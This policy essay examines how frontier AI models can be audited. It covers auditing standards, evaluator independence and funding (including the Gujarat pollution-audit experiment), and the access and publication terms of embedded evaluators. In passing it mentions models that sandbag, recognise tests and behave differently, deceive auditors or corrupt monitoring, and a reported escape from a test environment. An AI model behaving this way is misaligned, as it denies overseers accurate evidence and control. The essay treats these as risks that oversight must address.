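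Exact standards also need competent people to apply them. The PCAOB's rules require accountants to be competent in auditing and to have adequate knowledge of the subject. An accountant may rely on specialists, but must know enough to explain the objectives to them and judge whether their work met those objectives. An accounting firm could therefore hire red-teamers to test Heron, but it could not attach their results to a signed opinion without judging whether the tests met its objectives.

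California's SB 813 settled little about the competence of private verifiers and left a state agency to develop the entry requirements. BSA (2026), a trade group for business software companies, complained in August that the bill set no minimum experience and did not require accreditation, a record of similar work or independently validated methods. BSA opposed the bill, and its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which outside auditors might one day examine. Its list of missing qualifications is still sensible and close to what Desai, who heads an audit firm, wants.

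On this evidence, a standard-setting body could already write rules on how evaluators describe their tests, how many they run and what they disclose. It could not yet set a defensible pass mark for most dangerous abilities, because nobody knows how well test scores predict harm.

### What the existing documents settle

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006 are the most developed pair of standards, although companies still set their own objectives under 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for organizations that certify management systems (ISO, 2025).

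The headings of 42006 cover auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, surveillance of certified companies, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Nearly half of its 31 pages concern how much time an audit should take. These rules should make certificates more consistent, since a firm cannot win business by offering a very short audit. But they do not help an auditor decide whether Heron is dangerous, because no heading deals with testing a model or setting a threshold for its behavior.

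STREAM covers a much smaller subject in more detail. It is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its 28 criteria include:

- the result that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability
- the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test
- the number of questions, the scoring method and the uncertainty in the results
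- how people performed on the same test, or why that comparison would not make sense
- what evidence would prove the report's conclusion wrong
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release

Most of STREAM's criteria are easy for an outsider to check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied them to three frontier model reports that predated STREAM. If publishing a detail would help somebody misuse a model, the developer can instead show it to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publish that body's statement.

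McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM concerns the quality of reporting. A developer could meet every criterion while describing a poor test in detail, but the report would still be useful because other experts could see that the test was poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). The proposal's cost estimates are very uncertain.

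| Level | Length and rough cost | Main evidence | What the audit could still miss | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of several model versions, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Hidden systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, test logs, staff interviews, repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in areas outside the sample, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
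| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, power to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that the designers had never considered | Possibly late 2027 |

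The levels would help readers compare audits. Judged by them, most of today's assessments seem to deserve modest confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. Even AAL-2 assumes the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

Auditors at every assurance level would still need criteria to judge a developer against, drawn from company policies, regulations or industry practice. None of the proposal's sample conclusions is a finding that a model is safe or aligned. At AAL-1, the auditor found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release rule. The AAL-3 and AAL-4 examples concern undisclosed training runs and compliance with agreed restrictions.

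The Appia Foundation wants to fill the gap between general standards and actual tests. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched it in June with members including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. Appia plans two layers of free public specifications. One will cover requirements and guidance, and the other will cover assessment, including testing criteria and evaluation guidelines. Its work is separate from the European harmonized standards that the EU's AI Act relies on.

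Appia's plan includes passing evidence along the supply chain. If Calder showed that Heron met the relevant specification, a hospital software company that built on Heron could reuse the evidence and test only what it had added. This would avoid much repeated work, but Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. Heron might refuse every dangerous request in a chat window and still cause harm once the software company connects it to patient records and lets it act without approval. Appia would need to specify when evidence expires and which tests the software company must repeat.

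Several of Appia's member companies would help write the criteria and would also have to meet them. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor could treat Appia's criteria as suitable without much further inquiry only if experts wrote them through due process with public comment.

### Which should come first, standards or audits?

Industry groups say lawmakers are requiring audits too early. Illinois's SB 315 would make large frontier developers hire outside auditors. When legislators debated it, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). The bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession has not agreed on any for frontier AI.

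BSA made a similar argument in California, calling state designation of verifiers "premature" because the legislature had not decided which uses of AI need outside checks or what the checks should cover. It also warned that the state could favor particular benchmarks or methods before anyone knew which worked best. Amendments on August 24 strengthened the first point by removing the instruction for the state to develop its own safety standards while keeping the plan to designate verifiers.

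Supporters of audit requirements think that doing audits will produce the standards. Anthropic argued in 2024 that it was not obvious what tests would be appropriate, and that the way to find out was to prototype a testing regime and gather evidence about it. By June 2026 the company wanted binding rules. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of an Illinois bill to require audits, believed that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and it passed the House unanimously.

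TechNet's objection is weak where an auditor only has to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, when it promised. It is strong where the auditor must decide whether safeguards are adequate, and stronger still where the auditor must make a general finding of safety. Lawmakers could require audits of conduct now, require evaluators to publish their measurements of dangerous abilities, and wait before setting pass-fail thresholds for those measurements.

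Waiting for complete standards also has a drawback, because the companies that would be audited have much of the expertise needed to write the standards and little reason to hurry without a fixed date. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the White House accord contains no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test, but also warns that rules prescribing every safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Illinois legislators moved the start of their bill from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors and developers an extra year to agree on what an acceptable audit involves.

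## Independence when the developer pays the evaluator

Even with exact criteria, an evaluator can go easy on a developer by choosing the less demanding of two acceptable tests, accepting an explanation it should have questioned, or putting a worrying result in an appendix. An evaluator is independent if it has nothing to gain or lose from what it finds. By that definition, few AI evaluators are fully independent, and even some that take no fee are not.

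### Money, access and jobs

Money is the most obvious source of pressure. A developer that dislikes a report can hire a different evaluator next time, and the evaluator may lose much more than the fee. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, to place evaluators inside it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A harsh safety report could damage all of this business.

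On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside developers. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, says that no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, that no payment should depend on the findings, and that the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business" with developers. Accenture does not meet the last condition.

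A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out a different test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could arguably pass, because it has annual revenue of around $70 billion and would survive losing Anthropic as a client. The researchers' condition is better, since losing a client can hurt a firm badly without putting it out of business.

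An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer to grant it access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A developer can also offer more access as a reward. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has Anthropic's lowest tier of access. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights once SecureBio had finished reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. There is no sign that SecureBio softened its review, but the prospect of more access gives it a reason to do so.

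An evaluator can sometimes criticize a developer without losing access. METR's *Updates* reports that in March 2026 a METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. METR published the finding, and in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. This is encouraging, although a developer usually wants to hear about holes in its monitoring. A report that a finished model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of the relationship.

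The prospect of a future job is the least visible source of pressure on evaluators. People who can evaluate a frontier model can often get a job building one, usually for more money, so an evaluator may hope to work for the developer they are reporting on. Movement between the two sides also has benefits, because former developer employees know where to look for problems. Under American accounting law, if a member of an audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, the audit firm cannot audit that client for a year. A similar rule for AI would be easy to write, but it might discourage people from becoming evaluators, and there are already few of them.

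Personal contacts with evaluators can cause trouble for the developer's staff too. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC, 2026).

### When leniency pays

Suppose Calder hires a firm to evaluate Heron, and the firm finds something that Calder would rather not read. Whether it pays the firm to soften its report depends on four quantities:

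- **q** is the added chance that a critical report loses the client.
- **V** is the client's future value to the evaluator.
- **p** is the chance that leniency comes to light.
- **L** is what the evaluator loses if it does.

Leniency pays when q × V > p × L.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose future business from Calder, the developer, is worth $4 million to the evaluator, a critical report adds 0.3 to the chance of losing it, and exposure for a lenient report would cost the evaluator $10 million. Leniency then saves the evaluator an average of 0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million. Honesty is more profitable only if the probability of exposure, p, times $10 million exceeds that amount. So p must be above 0.12, meaning about one lenient report in eight would have to be exposed.

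L depends heavily on how many other clients the evaluator has. An evaluator with six clients worth $4 million each would lose $10 million if exposure drove away half of its business with the other five. The table keeps the assumption that half of the other business leaves, and varies the number of clients or the amount of business at stake.

| Invented case | Average gain from leniency (q × V) | Loss if exposed (L) | Chance of exposure above which honesty pays |
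|---|---|---|---|
| Six clients | $1.2 million | $10 million | 12% |
| Two clients | $1.2 million | $2 million | 60% |
| Thirty-one clients | $1.2 million | $60 million | 2% |
| Six clients, plus $40 million of other business with Calder that a critical report has a 5% chance of ending | $3.2 million | $10 million | 32% |

DeAngelo (1981) made the same argument about accountants in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*: a firm with many clients has more to lose by cheating for one of them. The last row is a little unfair to a company like Accenture, which would also have much more than $10 million to lose in a scandal.

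The penalty can be much smaller than in these examples. Scholl notes that accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined only $745,000. If that were the evaluator's whole loss, leniency would be profitable in every row of the table even if exposure were certain. The penalty can also come late. A loss of $10 million ten years from now is worth about $3.9 million today at a 10% discount rate, which raises the 12% threshold to 31%.

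For an evaluator that takes no fee, V is the value of continued access. For an individual employee, it may be a future salary. Nobody can estimate either one well, but both work the same way as a fee.

The model also assumes that people deliberately weigh their incentives. Max Bazerman and other psychologists have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's affairs cannot stay impartial even when they try. If they are right, changing the incentives might not help much, and evaluators who spend months working inside a developer would be especially likely to lose their impartiality. A field experiment in India offers some evidence on this.

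### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The scheme had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to requalify every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

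Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for a package of four changes, and the other 240 kept the old system:

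1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how close their readings were to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

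Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

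The new system reduced these false reports by about 80% and removed nearly 70% of the average gap between the pollution that auditors reported and the pollution that the colleges measured. Some cheating continued, as auditors still reported 39% of the dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at plants where the pool paid them than at plants that paid them directly. The improvement therefore did not come simply from honest firms volunteering for the new system, and auditors could still do accurate work despite close contact with clients. The comparison within firms is less certain for the gap between the audit and the back-check, because the estimate is smaller and a difference that large could arise by chance about one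 time in eight.

Plants under the new system also became cleaner. Six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, a modest difference. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the readings from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system.

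Plants had a reason to respond because the Gujarat regulator punished serious violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest reports would probably have changed much less if the regulator had never acted.

Because the four changes came as one package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay seems to have had its own effect, since reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when it began. But every auditor in the new system moved to accuracy pay at the same time, so something else could have caused part of the jump.

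There is also a good theoretical reason to think the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without back-checks leaves room for bribes. Back-checks alone are weak if plants can still choose an auditor known for leniency, and pooled pay doesn't stop them from doing so. In the model's terms, random assignment cut q, back-checks raised p, and accuracy pay gave auditors a definite loss if they were caught.

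### Credit ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made the change for corporate bonds in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change and rose to match them afterward. The increase came in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest. The comparison with Moody's strengthens the design because a change in the economy should have affected both agencies, but it does not show which agency's ratings were right to begin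 with.

The problem was worse with the structured products that contributed to the 2008 crisis. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, bundles debts and sells them in slices, and the safest slice usually carried the top grade, AAA. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the AAA slice larger than its main model supported. The adjustments tended to be largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA slice, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. A rating agency may have good reasons to depart from its model, but if it did, larger adjustments should not predict worse downgrades.

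Two other studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help separate bad incentives from honest mistakes. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the team that dealt with the banks. The other found that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Charging investors instead may not bring in enough money for a rating agency to do careful work, because once one investor has bought a rating, others can easily obtain it for free. AI safety reports would have the same problem. The public benefits most when everyone can read them, so nobody has much reason to buy a copy.

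Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when one of them had visited the factory before, or when the team had less experience or training. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because the audits were not assigned at random, and factories that pay for their own may differ from the rest in ways the data do not capture. The finding about repeat visits is still relevant to AI because an evaluator usually needs a long relationship with a developer to understand its systems.

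### What carries over to a few developers

The Gujarat experiment, the rating studies and the factory audits suggest that auditors are more lenient when the audited party pays them. They do not show how large the effect is among AI evaluators, because nobody has done the equivalent of back-checks on a large number of AI evaluations. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

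The main difference between the plant auditors and frontier evaluators is the number of possible clients. In 2009, 42 audit firms worked across the 473 plants, so an auditor who lost one plant could look for another. A frontier evaluator has perhaps six possible clients, and the table shows how much having so few weakens the incentive to be honest.

The small number of clients also makes cheating harder to detect statistically. In Gujarat, the crowding of readings just under the legal limit was strong evidence of fraud because there were so many readings. But if developers' safety policies all required extra safeguards once a model completed 40 of 100 hacking exercises, and six models scored between 35 and 39, nobody could tell whether the evaluators had been lenient or the scores were a coincidence.

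Random spot checks also deter AI evaluators less than they deterred auditors in Gujarat. An auditor there who falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, had an 89% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an evaluator who softened two reports a year would have only a 36% chance. Re-checking every report would solve this, and it is affordable because there are so few.

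Re-checking is easier for AI than for factories in one respect. Pollution changes from day to day, so an honest reading and a back-check can differ. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the evaluator tested, and a second team can run the same tests on it. But this only works for tests. If the evaluator concluded that Calder's safety culture is sound, the second team would be comparing its own opinion with the evaluator's.

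### Who pays the evaluators now

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, which applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. Its earlier policy on employee donations was less strict. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. She described METR as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

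METR still relies on developers for access and uses large amounts of free tokens (free use of their models), which it discloses. These tokens are a gift with monetary value, because an evaluator running long tests would otherwise have to buy them from the developer.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. That is a lot for an organization with fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR has used its independence to do awkward work without pay, including a review of how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

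Donors have interests of their own. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives, which is true but does not address its ties to investors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, is funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. There is no evidence that this affected any METR report, and a donor who worries about AI may want harsh reports even about a company he holds shares in. The link would still be worth disclosing in any METR assessment of Anthropic.

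Philanthropy can also make an organization dependent on a single source. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations to the research group, which builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, has given it at least $34 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A government cannot rely on donations to fund a compulsory audit system, since a donor may lose interest just as the law takes effect. It would also be odd for charities to keep paying for safety checks on companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

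Apollo Research started in Britain in 2023, also with philanthropic grants, and has since begun developing products and services to sell. This makes it less dependent on donors, but it also means the companies it assesses may be its customers or may influence other customers.

Commercial evaluators rely on clients and investors. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors expect growth, which probably means selling more services to companies that build or use AI. Such a firm could be quite independent of any one developer if most of its income came from businesses that buy models, because those businesses want to know which models fail.

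Anthropic's deal with Accenture is the clearest case of a developer paying its evaluator directly. The deal is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. More clients would make Accenture's evaluators less dependent on Anthropic, but would not change Accenture's other business with Anthropic. METR, by contrast, was planning to pay for its own work inside Anthropic.

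### Insurers as the client

Anyone who loses money when a product fails has a good reason to want it tested honestly. Fire insurers were nervous about the electric lighting at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 and turned to a young electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it. In 1894 he used insurers' money to open the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The insurers had reason to want strict tests because they would have to pay for the fires if the tests were too lenient.

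Manufacturers later took over funding the laboratory through fees, and its mark kept its value, partly because insurers and building inspectors kept relying on it. So a developer-pays model can work if those who use the results bear the losses from mistakes and can reject a careless certificate. Investors who used credit ratings in 2006 also stood to lose money, but many did not look closely because the rules they operated under required only the right grade.

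The AI Underwriting Company is trying something similar by combining its AIUC-1 standard with audits and insurance. An insurer that writes the standard and sells the policy has a reason to keep the standard easy enough to attract customers, but it also pays when a customer's agent does damage. The arrangement should work reasonably well for frequent, moderate losses, such as wrong refunds from a customer-service agent, because the insurer will soon see whether its standard predicts claims.

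Relying on insurers works less well for catastrophes, which are too rare for insurers to learn from as they did from fires in the 1890s. Insurance policies also have limits. An insurer covering up to $100 million would bear only 1% of a $10 billion disaster, so it would have a financial stake in only a small part of the harm. Insurers may also prefer to avoid the risk altogether. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI liabilities from some business policies. Compulsory insurance with very high limits would address some of this, if insurers were willing to sell it.

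### Pools and levies

Anthropic says it would rather not pay evaluators directly. In its announcement of the Accenture deal, it wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that, in the long term, the money should come from pooled or government sources. It took the same position in its June 2026 policy framework. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization in Washington, also wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, so that AI audits do not repeat the mistakes of bond ratings.

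Pooled funding would keep a developer from tying an evaluator's payment to a particular report. If six developers paid equal shares into a fund that paid the evaluators, Calder could not cut an evaluator's fee in response to a critical report about Heron. It could only threaten to leave the pool. That threat would be serious if membership were voluntary, since the fund would lose a sixth of its income.

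The companies could start a voluntary pool now, and they have already done so on a small scale. In 2023 their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, set up an AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million from developers and philanthropists for independent research, including evaluations. Money does not seem to be the obstacle to a bigger pool. Yearly assessments of the six companies that signed the White House accord, at $5 million each, would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic's pledge of $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, although that money is for building capacity as well as for assessments.

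Deciding who controls the fund is harder. If the developers appoint its board, an evaluator will worry about offending the board instead of the client. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organizations control oversight. A single fund that pays for nearly all evaluation would concentrate control in this way whoever ran it. Its managers could refuse to fund a method they disliked, and evaluators who disagreed would have almost no other source of funding. Continuing philanthropic support for a few evaluators would help protect against that.

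A levy is a pooled fund that companies must pay into. The PCAOB gets most of its budget this way. Lawmakers could spare small companies by basing an AI levy on the computing power a developer uses for training or on its revenue from AI. Under a levy, companies can't threaten to withdraw their funding, but they can lobby the legislature to cut the rate. Fixing the rate for several years at a time would help limit this pressure.

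Funding evaluators from general taxation has a similar weakness. The British and American testing institutes are funded this way and do not need developers' fees, but a new administration can change their budgets or priorities. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that some government role is necessary anyway. He told CNBC that without one, evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could end up "rubber-stamping" those developers' models.

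### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic supports pooled funding, but that is only half of the Gujarat reform. The developer would no longer pay the evaluator directly, but it could still choose the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to independence. If Calder can choose among five evaluators and a pool pays whichever it picks, evaluators still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The chosen evaluator's fee for the current report is safe, but Calder decides whether to hire it for the next one.

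Having a third party assign evaluators would solve that problem. In 2010 the Senate voted to have an independent board assign credit rating agencies to new structured products, but the final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never set up the board. Scholl objects that random assignment destroys the reward for developing better methods. The Gujarat experiment partly answers this objection. Auditors there could not compete for clients, but they could earn more by being accurate, which gives a firm a reason to improve its measurements, at least for things that a second team can measure again.

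Assigning evaluators to developers is difficult when there are so few evaluators. Perhaps four organizations could assess a frontier model's hacking skills well, and if one of them has a consulting contract with Calder, only three are left. Calder cannot refuse the evaluator it is assigned, but it can be friendly to all three, and each of them knows it will probably be assigned to Calder again within a year or two. Evaluators also specialize in different things, so a pure lottery would sometimes send an expert in biological weapons to examine a company's monitoring of its AI agents.

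A more practical version would draw two evaluators for each major model from a short list of those qualified for the task, excluding any with other business with the developer. The two would work separately on the most important questions and publish their own conclusions. In a small market, this would work roughly as back-checks did in Gujarat, because an evaluator that softened its report would risk the other contradicting it. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the September letter on independence made a similar recommendation, that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

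Double assessment would cost about twice as much, which the pledges suggest developers could afford. It would also take much more time from the few people able to do the work, so a sensible scheme might use it only for the most capable new models and assign a single evaluator to each of the others.

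## Access to models and freedom to publish findings

A pooled fund can pay an evaluator's fee, but the developer still owns the model and the records. Even an evaluator that takes no money from Calder sees only what Calder shows it and publishes only what its agreement with Calder allows. Calder could therefore get a milder report without paying for it, by leaving its riskiest model out of the scope, allowing two days on site instead of two months, or declaring an awkward result confidential.

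When developers control publication, the public can be misled even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators examine ten models and find serious problems in three. If developers block two of the three bad reports, readers see eight reports, one of which describes a serious problem. They would reasonably estimate that about 13% of the models examined had serious problems, when the true figure is 30%.

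### What each kind of access can show

Most outside testing relies on "black-box" access, in which the evaluator sends requests to a model and reads the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two stronger kinds. White-box access lets evaluators inspect the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can then mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which help evaluators examine how the model was built and aim their tests at likely problems. Casper and colleagues concluded that readers cannot interpret an audit properly unless they know what access the auditor had.

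*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access, because it produces evidence about the particular system, works whatever the model's design, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That now looks too optimistic, because frontier models can sometimes recognize a test and may then behave differently.

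Applied to Heron, the kinds of access support quite different conclusions:

| Access | What an evaluator could conclude | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How Heron answered the requests sent, with the safeguards that customers get | Heron may have a dangerous ability that the safeguards hide |
| Version without safeguards | What Heron can do for somebody who gets past the safeguards | Heron may underperform on purpose |
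| Chain of thought (the reasoning Heron writes out before answering) | Whether Heron mentions being tested or holding back | The written reasoning may be incomplete |
| Model internals | Whether further training or direct attacks bring out more ability | Methods for interpreting internals are immature |
| Training data and records | Whether test questions leaked into training, or training rewarded deception | Calder may choose which records to hand over |
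| Staff | Which incidents and doubts the documents omit | Staff may fear for their jobs |
| Internal messages | What Calder's staff knew before the release | People may discuss sensitive matters elsewhere |

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. The minutes of Calder's board committee would quickly show that it approved Heron's release two days after the launch, which an evaluator could not learn from a month with the model's weights. But the minutes would be poor evidence of Heron's hacking skill.

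Developers have already given outside evaluators several kinds of access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators of hacking and biological risks tested models with and without safeguards, and other organizations read chains of thought, which let them identify sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning.

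Some reviews rely mainly on documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages left out of the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. These materials are enough to judge whether Anthropic's argument is coherent, but reviewers working from documents have to trust the measurements in them.

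Developers have a serious reason to limit access, because the details that matter most for judging a model's risk can also be valuable trade secrets, and an evaluator may soon work for a rival. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks, and evaluators now accept some of these. In a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems in the summer of 2026, outside researchers worked on site with an escort and used company devices that never left the building.

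### The contracts of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

Evaluators have often worked under restrictive terms. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show that evaluators needed its written approval before publishing anything and had to keep the contract terms confidential. The terms were still restrictive for the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose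 the redactions on their own.

Reuters reported Anthropic's new terms in October. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described two of OpenAI's four agreements. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of all four in his AI newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | Scope | Contact with staff | Publication |
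|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; six people with access roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI; six people for four months | Staff on an approved list; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
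| METR at OpenAI | Behavior contrary to OpenAI's intentions in its largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Will publish what it learns as the work proceeds |

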